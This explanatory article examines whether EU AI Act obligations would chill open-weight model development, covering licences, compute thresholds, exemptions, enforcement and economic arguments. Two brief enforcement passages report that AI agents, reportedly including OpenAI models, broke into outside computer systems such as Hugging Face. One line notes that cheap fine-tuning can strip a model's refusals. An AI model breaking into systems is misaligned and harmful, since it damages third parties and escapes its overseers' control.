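# Open-source general-purpose AI models: would legal obligations chill their development?

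## Open models and the dispute over regulating them

A general-purpose AI model is software that has learned from a broad body of text, images or other data and can do many different tasks, such as answering questions, writing code or translating. Some developers keep their models on their own machines and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to download, run, change and pass on. Lawmakers who regulate AI have to decide what to require of developers who publish their models. Supporters of open development have warned since 2022 that heavy legal obligations would lead many of these developers to publish less, or nothing. Critics respond that giving a risky model away doesn't make it less risky.

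Many texts use the term "foundation model", which means nearly the same as "general-purpose model". The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) define it as a model that is trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

### From weights to a product

A model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture determines which calculations the model performs and in what order. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. Most large language models have billions of them, and they start out more or less random. During training, software feeds the model an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Running the finished model on a new input is called inference.

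A model's weights are a file, which is important for the law because anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model and train it further without asking the developer.

*Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a July 2023 position paper by the research lab EleutherAI and five allied organisations, explains why a model file is harder to understand than ordinary software. Source code is usually enough to explain what an ordinary program does, but a model's behaviour also depends on its training data, the code that trained it and the tests its developers used along the way, none of which is visible in the finished product.

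The first developer, who does the pre-training, bears most of the expense. Pre-training is the long run on general data that produces a usable base model. A downstream developer can then fine-tune the base by training it further on a smaller set of data (legal documents, say, or Slovak text) at a small fraction of the original cost. Someone else may compress the weights so the model runs on a cheaper machine. Repositories such as Hugging Face store the files for download (over 250,000 models by mid-2023, according to the coalition), and cloud companies run popular models for customers who own no hardware. Product builders then put a model in an app, which is all that most users see.

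The photo app Lensa shows how long this chain can get. LAION, a nonprofit, published a dataset of images with captions. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on that dataset, and Lensa's makers used it to turn customers' photographs into glamorous portraits. The app also produced sexualised pictures of women. According to EleutherAI and its allies, a reporter could search the dataset because it was public, and find particular images that encouraged this behaviour. Openness let an outsider find the cause, but it also let Lensa's makers build a product on a model they had not trained, and it is not at all obvious which organisation in the chain should have caught the problem first.

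### Degrees of release

Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, are at one end of the range. Outsiders can use them only through a service that the developer controls. The developer sees the requests, can screen them for signs of misuse and can close accounts.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is an example. Users can run such a model on their own computers, paying only for hardware and electricity, or hire a third party to host it, and their data need never reach the developer. *MIT Technology Review*, as summarized by *Media Monitor* (2026), notes that a downloaded model has none of the filters that surround a closed service, and that nobody can revoke access to it. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese.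 *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3 among them.

A few developers publish nearly everything. Ai2, an American research institute, releases its Olmo language models with the weights, the training code, the full training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment that used these materials and would not have been possible with the weights alone. A research team inserted new facts into the training data and watched the model memorise and later forget them.

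People often call the last two kinds "open source" without distinction, and a good deal of confusion follows. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. Under version 1.0, the Open Source Initiative requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little to someone who lacks the materials, so the definition also lists what a developer must hand over:

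- the parameters, meaning the weights and other learned settings;
- the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it;
- information about the training data, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The third item, information about the data, was worded as a compromise. A developer must share whatever data the law allows it to share and say where others can find or buy the rest. Data that nobody may lawfully pass on, such as patient records, can stay private if the developer describes them in detail. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this by arguing that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of fully open data. Some critics wanted that stricter rule for the sake of reproducibility and security.

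Even so, few well-known models qualify. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and Google's T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed. BLOOM, a multilingual model from a large academic collaboration, would probably have passed with different legal terms, so a licence can disqualify a model, as a missing dataset can. Little has changed since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data information the definition requires.

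Legislators have not adopted the Open Source Initiative's definition. According to the European Commission (2025), a model qualifies for the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act if it has a free licence, public weights, and public information on its architecture and use, but its developer does not have to publish the training data. A model can therefore be open source under European law but only open-weight under the Initiative's definition. Below, "open-weight" covers every model with downloadable weights, and "open-source" covers only those whose licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share them.

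### Training compute

Lawmakers also need some way to tell a student's experiment from one of the largest models in the world before anyone has tested either. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or one multiplication. For language models the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

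where C is the compute, P the number of parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and D the number of tokens in training. A token is a word or a piece of one, and text that the model sees twice counts twice.

The 6 is the number of operations for each weight and each token in training. When a token passes forward through the model, each weight takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then calculates how each weight should change. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI development, puts the backward pass at twice as many operations as the forward pass, or four, which brings the total to six.

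According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission's working test for a general-purpose model is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, a small model can exceed the threshold when a larger one does not. The Commission gives examples based on real, unnamed models. One with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion), which is below the threshold. Another with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it.

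Compute measures the work that went into a model, which may have little to do with the size of the file. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by Epoch AI's count (the rule-of-thumb formula gives 4.0 × 10^23). A much newer model in the Commission's list has only one billion parameters but took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

For many current models, P should be the number of active parameters. These models use a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of the model's parts, and the idle weights do no arithmetic. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and uses 49 billion at a time, according to Digital Applied (2026). If such a model were trained on a hypothetical 30 trillion tokens, the active parameters would give about 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the total would give nearly 3 × 10^26. Using the total would wrongly put the model above 10^25 FLOP, the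 AI Act's threshold for presuming "systemic risk".

### How the dispute began

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, hardly addressed general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems by use, with strict duties for high-risk ones, so a model with no particular use fell outside it. Member state governments, negotiating in the Council, at first wanted to keep it that way, but in 2022 they added general-purpose systems to the text, including open-source ones. *AI Act and Open Source*, a running record kept by Open Future, an advocacy group that took part in the dispute, covers the arguments that followed.

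The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wrote with other civil-society groups that one general-purpose system may underlie several hundred applications, and that a fault in the system affects them all. The groups described the providers of such systems as "only a handful" and "very well-resourced". The US government objected that a supplier often cannot know how others will use its model, so some of the proposed duties would be impossible to carry out. At the Brookings Institution, Alex Engler argued that regulating open-source models would endanger their contributors and probably do little to improve how the models were used.

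After OpenAI released ChatGPT, a side issue in the negotiations became a central one. The European Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* procedure file. That text exempted AI components under free and open-source licences, unless a provider put them on the market as part of a high-risk system or one of a few other regulated kinds. The exemption did not cover foundation models. A new Article 28b set out duties for their providers, expressly including those who released models under open licences.

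Open developers objected at once, partly to the drafting. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), written when the committees approved the text in May, contrasts Article 28b with a recital, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, which said that posting components on an open repository did not count as placing them on the market. A volunteer who uploaded a foundation model could not tell which passage applied. Developers also questioned whether they had the capacity to comply. Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* predicts a "significant chilling effect" on collaborative research, meaning that the cost or uncertainty of the rules would prevent lawful and useful work. Stability AI had a commercial interest in the outcome, but nonprofits made the same point. EleutherAI, which had been a volunteer group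 for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, asked who in such a group would run a quality management system or keep documents for ten years.

The Future of Life Institute's letter was about a few rich companies, while the July position paper was about research collectives. The position paper cited a count of the 20 most popular generative-AI projects on GitHub, of which large technology companies owned two. The count is weak evidence about who trains foundation models, because a project on GitHub is often code built around somebody else's model. The coalition proposed tiered duties rather than a blanket exemption. Basic duties of transparency, documentation and risk assessment would apply to every foundation model in service or on the market, and heavier ones to models in commercial use or above some threshold. The compromise of December 2023 also had two tiers, and it excused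 open-source models from some of the duties.

The argument continued after that, and the models have since become far more capable. Hedlin reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. In September Anthropic published a report calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. The heads of Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, which both have money at stake, take different positions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution about open release, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to build more open models.

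People still disagree about whether those who release a model's weights should have the same legal duties as developers of closed models, lighter duties, or none. Some argue that duties written for large companies would stop useful models from appearing, so open developers should be largely exempt. Others argue that open release creates risks nobody can monitor or undo afterwards, so open developers should have at least the same duties as closed ones. A third group would base duties on what a model can do, or on how much its developer actually discloses, and would not reduce them just because the weights can be downloaded.

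## What European law asks of those who release a model's weights

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a suitable licence from most of the paperwork it requires of closed developers, unless the model is among the most advanced. The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

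The Act leaves open some questions that developers need answered, including how to tell whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer many of these. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

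### Who counts as the provider

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A provider can be a company, a university or a single person anywhere in the world, even if they give the model away.

The Commission has clarified that uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, a point the Parliament's 2023 text left unclear. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository. When a consortium publishes a model, the provider is usually the coordinator.

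Some academic and volunteer projects may still fall outside the Act, because it covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission refers readers to its general handbook on product law for the meaning of that phrase. It dropped several small models from the examples behind one of its thresholds because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research and it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This hints at how the Commission sees research groups, but it does not exempt them from the Act.

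A developer can also keep a model outside the Act's scope by excluding its use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the provider and is responsible for the model, even though it did not train it.

### Sorting models by compute

Three of Meta's Llama models show how the two compute thresholds, 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for systemic risk, work in practice. The figures use the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens:

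- Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. That gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the mark for a general-purpose model.
- Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The basic duties cover it, but it would need about fourteen times as much compute to reach the systemic-risk threshold.
- Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes systemic risk.

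Llama 2 7B is a borderline case, even though its estimated training compute is below 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, so the true figure could be as high as 1.1 × 10^23. The threshold is also only indicative. A model below it can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, while a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. A recital of the Act describes generality in terms of at least a billion parameters and a large amount of data, and Llama 2 7B seems to meet that description. A cautious developer with a model of this size would probably assume that the duties apply.

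For the 10^25 threshold, the developer has to count nearly all the compute that adds to a model's capabilities. That includes fine-tuning before release and generating private synthetic data (text that another model has written for training). A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. Failed experiments, safety tests and synthetic data that anyone can download don't count.

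The compute used to train a "parent" model also does not count towards the total for a smaller model distilled from it, that is, trained on its outputs. This leaves a sizeable gap, because a developer can train a very large model, distil it into a smaller one and publish only the smaller one, which may be far more capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can deal with such a case by designating the model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

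### The basic duties

Article 53(1) of the Act contains four duties, and Article 54 adds one for providers based outside the EU. Open-source developers who meet the conditions described below are exempt from three of these five duties.

| Duty | Qualifying open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | No | Yes | Yes |
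| Information for downstream developers, Art. 53(1)(b) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU, Art. 54 (non-EU providers) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notification and risk management, Arts. 52 and 55 | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation describes the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must keep it up to date and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The information for downstream developers covers the model's intended tasks, what a company needs to build it into a product, and the type and origin of the training data. According to the Commission, providers must supply this information without waiting for a request.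 A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before placing the model on the market.

In recital 102, the legislators justified the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and growth, and that a developer who publishes the weights along with information on architecture and use has already been highly transparent. The developer doesn't have to write documentation for particular readers because much of it is available to everyone. This also limits how much work the exemption saves, since an open developer has to publish a description of the model's abilities, limits and technical requirements to qualify, and that covers a good part of what downstream developers would have received anyway. The exemption mainly spares developers from having to document training and testing for the authorities and, if they are a small team outside Europe, from having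 to appoint a representative.

Developers who release a model's weights under an open licence must still have a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. EU copyright law allows developers to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, and the policy must ensure that the developer finds and respects such reservations. For the summary, developers use an AI Office template to name the main datasets and list the web domains that supplied most of the scraped text. Legislators kept both duties because releasing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Their full reasoning is on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page.

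As a result, every open developer has to disclose something about its training data, though much less than the Open Source Initiative's definition demands.

The provider of a model that was on the market before August 2025 does not have to retrain it or make it unlearn anything if that is impossible, or track down information about its training data if doing so would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must still disclose and justify any gaps.

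### Qualifying for the exemption

To count as open-source, a model must have a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. Developers may require credit, and they may require anyone who redistributes the model to do so under the same terms. For security reasons, they may also check who is downloading the model, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.

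The Commission lists several terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on redistributing the model or its components;
- a threshold on the number of users, above which a company needs another licence;
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The Commission's statements on safety terms are in some tension. In one paragraph it allows no restrictions on use apart from attribution and share-alike conditions. In a later one it also accepts terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Open Source Initiative's definition has no such exception, so a model whose licence bans dangerous uses could fail to meet that definition and still count as open source under the AI Act.

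The Commission denies the exemption to developers who monetise access to a model, even if they give the weights away. A developer loses the exemption by charging commercial users while academics use the model for free, by making people buy support to get access, or by hosting the model only on its own site and showing advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access also counts as monetisation, unless the data is used only for the model's security. A developer can still sell optional services alongside a free model, including support, extra tools and premium versions with more features. A company that publishes its weights and also sells access to a hosted copy should keep the exemption, as long as nobody needs the hosted copy to use the model.

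The usage information that the developer publishes with the weights and architecture must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it into a product.

Llama 3.1's licence fails this test. It permits commercial use, modification and redistribution, but any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must request a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. This clause closely matches the user threshold on the Commission's list, so Meta loses the exemption even though the clause affects only a handful of companies. Meta must therefore produce both sets of documentation for the 8-billion model. The clause makes no difference for the 405-billion model, which would not have qualified for the exemption under any licence.

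The licence that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2 in 2025 is a harder case. It is an ordinary permissive licence, except that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". This duty depends on scale, like Meta's, but it requires only credit, which the Commission allows, so the licence probably qualifies for the exemption. A developer that reserved the right to refuse very large users would lose the exemption.

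### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer of a model classed as having systemic risk loses the whole exemption and must produce the documentation, appoint a representative if it is based outside the EU, and meet the further duties in Articles 52 and 55.

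Under recital 104 of the AI Act, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt the provider of a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations. This follows from the logic of the exemption for open models, since published information about a model's architecture can replace documentation of it, but not a test of whether the model helps people carry out cyberattacks.

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or once it knows that the model will. Developers allocate compute well in advance, so the deadline can pass before training begins. In the notification, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.

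The developer can argue at the same time that its model isn't among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of complying with the duties. The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, which could help open developers. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the best models of 2024, but a new model with the same abilities would now be far behind, and its developer would have a reasonable case.

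Under Article 51(3), the Commission can also change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and it says it must do so when technological developments make it necessary. If the threshold were higher, some large open models could again qualify for the exemption. The Commission would also have to rely more on designating models individually, because developers can get more capability from the same compute as algorithms become more efficient.

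Article 55 then requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that come from other people's use of the model;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

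These duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, from pre-training through its use after release. The developer of a closed model runs the service throughout that time, but the developer of an open-weight model still has these duties after thousands of other people have downloaded copies.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that turns the Act's general duties into specific measures. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers of qualifying open-source models need only the copyright chapter. Its commitments include respecting machine-readable opt-outs when collecting web data and giving rightsholders a contact for complaints. The safety and security chapter is for systemic-risk models.

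A developer that follows the safety chapter first writes a Safety and Security Framework setting out how it will identify and analyse risks, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. It must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. For each model, it then gives the AI Office a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

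The Code also covers who does this work inside the organisation. A developer has to assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of these measures, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries. The arrangements look more like the structure of a bank than that of a research collective. However, few collectives can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, so the mismatch is less serious than it would be if the basic duties required this structure.

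The safety chapter does not forbid publishing a systemic-risk model's weights, and its commitment on security explicitly allows for it. A developer has to guard the weights only until it publishes or securely deletes them, and it can skip the security measures for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. Before releasing any systemic-risk model, though, the developer must decide that the risk of releasing it in the planned form is acceptable, and put its reasons in writing.

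Signing the Code has practical advantages. The Commission checks mainly whether signatories follow the Code, and may take this into account when it sets a fine. Providers who don't sign must show that they comply in another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists non-signatories' reports among the documents to submit to the AI Office.

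For now, even a developer who follows the Code to the letter can't be certain that it has met its legal duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only official "harmonised standards" create a legal presumption that a provider complies. The Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models.

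### When a modifier becomes a provider

Releasing a model's weights lets others modify it, so the law also needs a rule for modifiers. The Commission treats them as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train all 8 billion parameters on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens, already a substantial project for a small company, takes about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training on the same extra data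 takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would have favoured people who modify small models.

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk one. For someone modifying the 8-billion-parameter Llama without this information, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a seventh of the usual figure. The exemption doesn't require open developers to disclose the number of training tokens, but those who don't disclose it leave downstream developers with less compute to use before they reach the threshold.

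A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. The exception is a systemic-risk model, for which the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

Compute is a poor measure of changes to a model's safeguards. A short fine-tuning run uses very little compute but can teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests, which may alter its risk a great deal. Under the one-third test, whoever does this is not a provider. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification will change the risk. This implies that smaller modifications are foreseeable, and that the developer who publishes the weights should account for them in its own risk assessment.

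### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and left the duties on general-purpose models on schedule. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that negotiators kept 2 August 2026 as the date for enforcing those duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide that lists eleven changes, confirms that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

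Two of the changes could still affect open developers. Legislators gave the Commission exclusive power over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. An open developer that runs a chatbot on its own model therefore answers to the Commission's AI Office for both the model and the chatbot, while an unrelated company that runs a chatbot on the same weights normally answers to national authorities for it. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission's new powers over such systems include inspections and periodic penalty payments. A draft regulation of October 2026 would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

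The other change is a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material because their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. The omnibus itself, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions several possible precautions. Some, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, stay with the weights when someone downloads them. Others, such as detecting abuse, depend on running the service.

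Open developers are not exempt from the ban. If people get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, and a recital lists open-source release as one of the circumstances to consider in deciding what is reasonable. This differs from the approach to general-purpose models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information from a provider, evaluate its models, order it to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, including a nonprofit with almost no income. The Commission has promised a proportionate approach, and nothing suggests that it would fine a small lab nearly that much. Stan notes in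 *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, and that refusing a request for information is itself an offence.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office now expects providers to have determined whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, drafted their documents and appointed a representative. Providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so it sees these requests first-hand, but it also earns money from the requirement to appoint a representative.

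Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including developers who had not published a training summary or had ignored informal enquiries. Virkkunen didn't name any of the companies, so it isn't clear how many publish their weights. But the wider set of requests concerned copyright and training data, the basic duties that open-source developers still have, so an open licence would have been no reason to leave a company out.

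On 11 September, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, what the Commission could do about them under the Act. He replied that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies' leading models are closed.

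It is less certain how much the AI Office can check for itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes a new promise of "adequate resources" for enforcement, but that promise is subject to the normal budget procedure and sets no number of staff. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints from the public, downstream developers and whistleblowers. But according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

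Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results, and to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. Publishing the weights makes part of this easier, since the AI Office can test an open-weight model without asking for access. But the Office can't work out the training compute from the weights alone, because they show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. It has to rely on the developer's estimate of the token count or make one itself.

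## The case that obligations would chill open development

The exemption in the AI Act reflects an argument that open developers have made since 2022. A developer who publishes a model's weights pays the whole cost of complying with the law, while other people get most of the benefit. Even a modest duty could therefore lead the developer not to publish, and the people who would have used the model could lose far more than the developer saves.

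### Who gains from an open model

EleutherAI trained more than two dozen language models on computing time it received as grants, and published them with its code and data. According to EleutherAI and its allies, others fine-tuned the models to work in Spanish and German, trained Romanian and Slovak models of their own, and built commercial products with EleutherAI's components. They didn't have to pay EleutherAI or ask its permission.

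The developer of a closed model can charge for every request, but once a model's weights are public, any cloud company can run it and keep the fee. Nagle and Yue (2025) explain in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that these hosts compete on price, so customers pay for little more than the computing power. The developer of an open model can also sell hosted access, but it faces the same price competition.

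Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Their estimate comes from an economic model, fitted to data from Hugging Face, in which developers choose how open to make their AI models and downstream developers then choose which to use. They suggest that companies publish models anyway because they expect to learn from what others do with them, use this to improve the next model, and attract more users later. However, Jamison and Yu didn't observe these later gains. They assumed that companies choose sensibly and calculated how large the gains would have to be to justify those choices.

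A hypothetical example shows how a new duty could stop a developer from publishing a model. Suppose that publishing the weights costs the developer €250,000 in staff time and lost sales but brings in €300,000 through reputation, recruitment and later business. Other people gain €5 million from using the model. If the duty adds €100,000 to the cost, the developer's €50,000 gain becomes a €50,000 loss, so it doesn't publish. The duty therefore leaves the developer €50,000 worse off and deprives other people of €5 million in benefits.

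In symbols, the developer publishes if

b > c + d

where b is its own benefit, c is its cost and d is the cost of the duty. The release is worthwhile for society as a whole if

b + s > c + d + h

where s is what other people gain and h is the harm they suffer. Neither s nor h affects the developer's decision. Supporters of an exemption emphasise s, while their opponents emphasise h: a developer who doesn't pay for the harm may publish a model that it should have kept back. The duty also makes no difference to a developer who stands to gain millions, so the size of the chilling effect depends on how many developers are close to the line.

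### Small developers and strangers' products

Stability AI accepted in 2023 that the European Parliament's proposed duties might be feasible for a "sophisticated corporate developer with a well-resourced compliance department". It objected that the same duties would apply to independent researchers and people who had only fine-tuned someone else's model. A fine-tuner may never have seen the original training data, and so can't check it for bias. Stability AI also objected to requiring "state of the art" methods, since a few rich companies would probably decide what those were.

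The coalition's July 2023 position paper made similar complaints. A quality management system needs a final product to set standards for and staff who understand both the law and the technology, but a research project often has neither. Volunteers who train a model on a borrowed computing cluster can't measure the energy used, because only the cluster's operator can. Independent auditors cost money, and the coalition considered them unnecessary for many models, especially since any expert can examine an open one.

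Most of these complaints were about a draft of the Act. The adopted version doesn't require a quality management system for general-purpose models. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* acknowledges that many of the practices the Act does require are already common in open-source projects, so a project that already publishes good documentation has little to add.

Legal uncertainty is harder to remove. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the legislators meant not to regulate science but didn't account for AI researchers' practice of publishing models and code alongside their papers. A university group that uploads a model still has to decide whether it is acting "in the course of a commercial activity". Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the exemptions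 are "not blank cheques" and urges developers to find out which obligations apply to them. Even exempt developers have to do this work, and a cautious university lawyer may advise against publishing.

Developers also worry about being held responsible for products they did not make. The coalition points out that open-source software developed under licences that disclaim warranty and liability, so a programmer could contribute a fix without being liable for every product that later included it. It wanted the AI Act to follow the approach it saw in two other EU proposals, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive. Both proposals exempted non-commercial supply and collaborative development, and left a manufacturer who used an open component responsible for the finished product.

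Some supporters of an exemption wanted to go further than the coalition. Open Future's record of the dispute includes a 2022 paper for the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, in which Alex Engler and Andrea Renda proposed exempting the publication of open-source models entirely and regulating only their deployment and use. In its 2023 letter to Parliament, the coalition accepted that the law should cover open systems in commercial or high-risk use, and asked only for the removal of a clause that covered every general-purpose model.

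### Stability AI's amendments

Stability AI turned the argument into proposed legal text. Under its amendments, a developer would ask three questions:

1. Is this a foundation model? An authority would set criteria for capability and versatility, which would exclude weather models and tools that only classify content.
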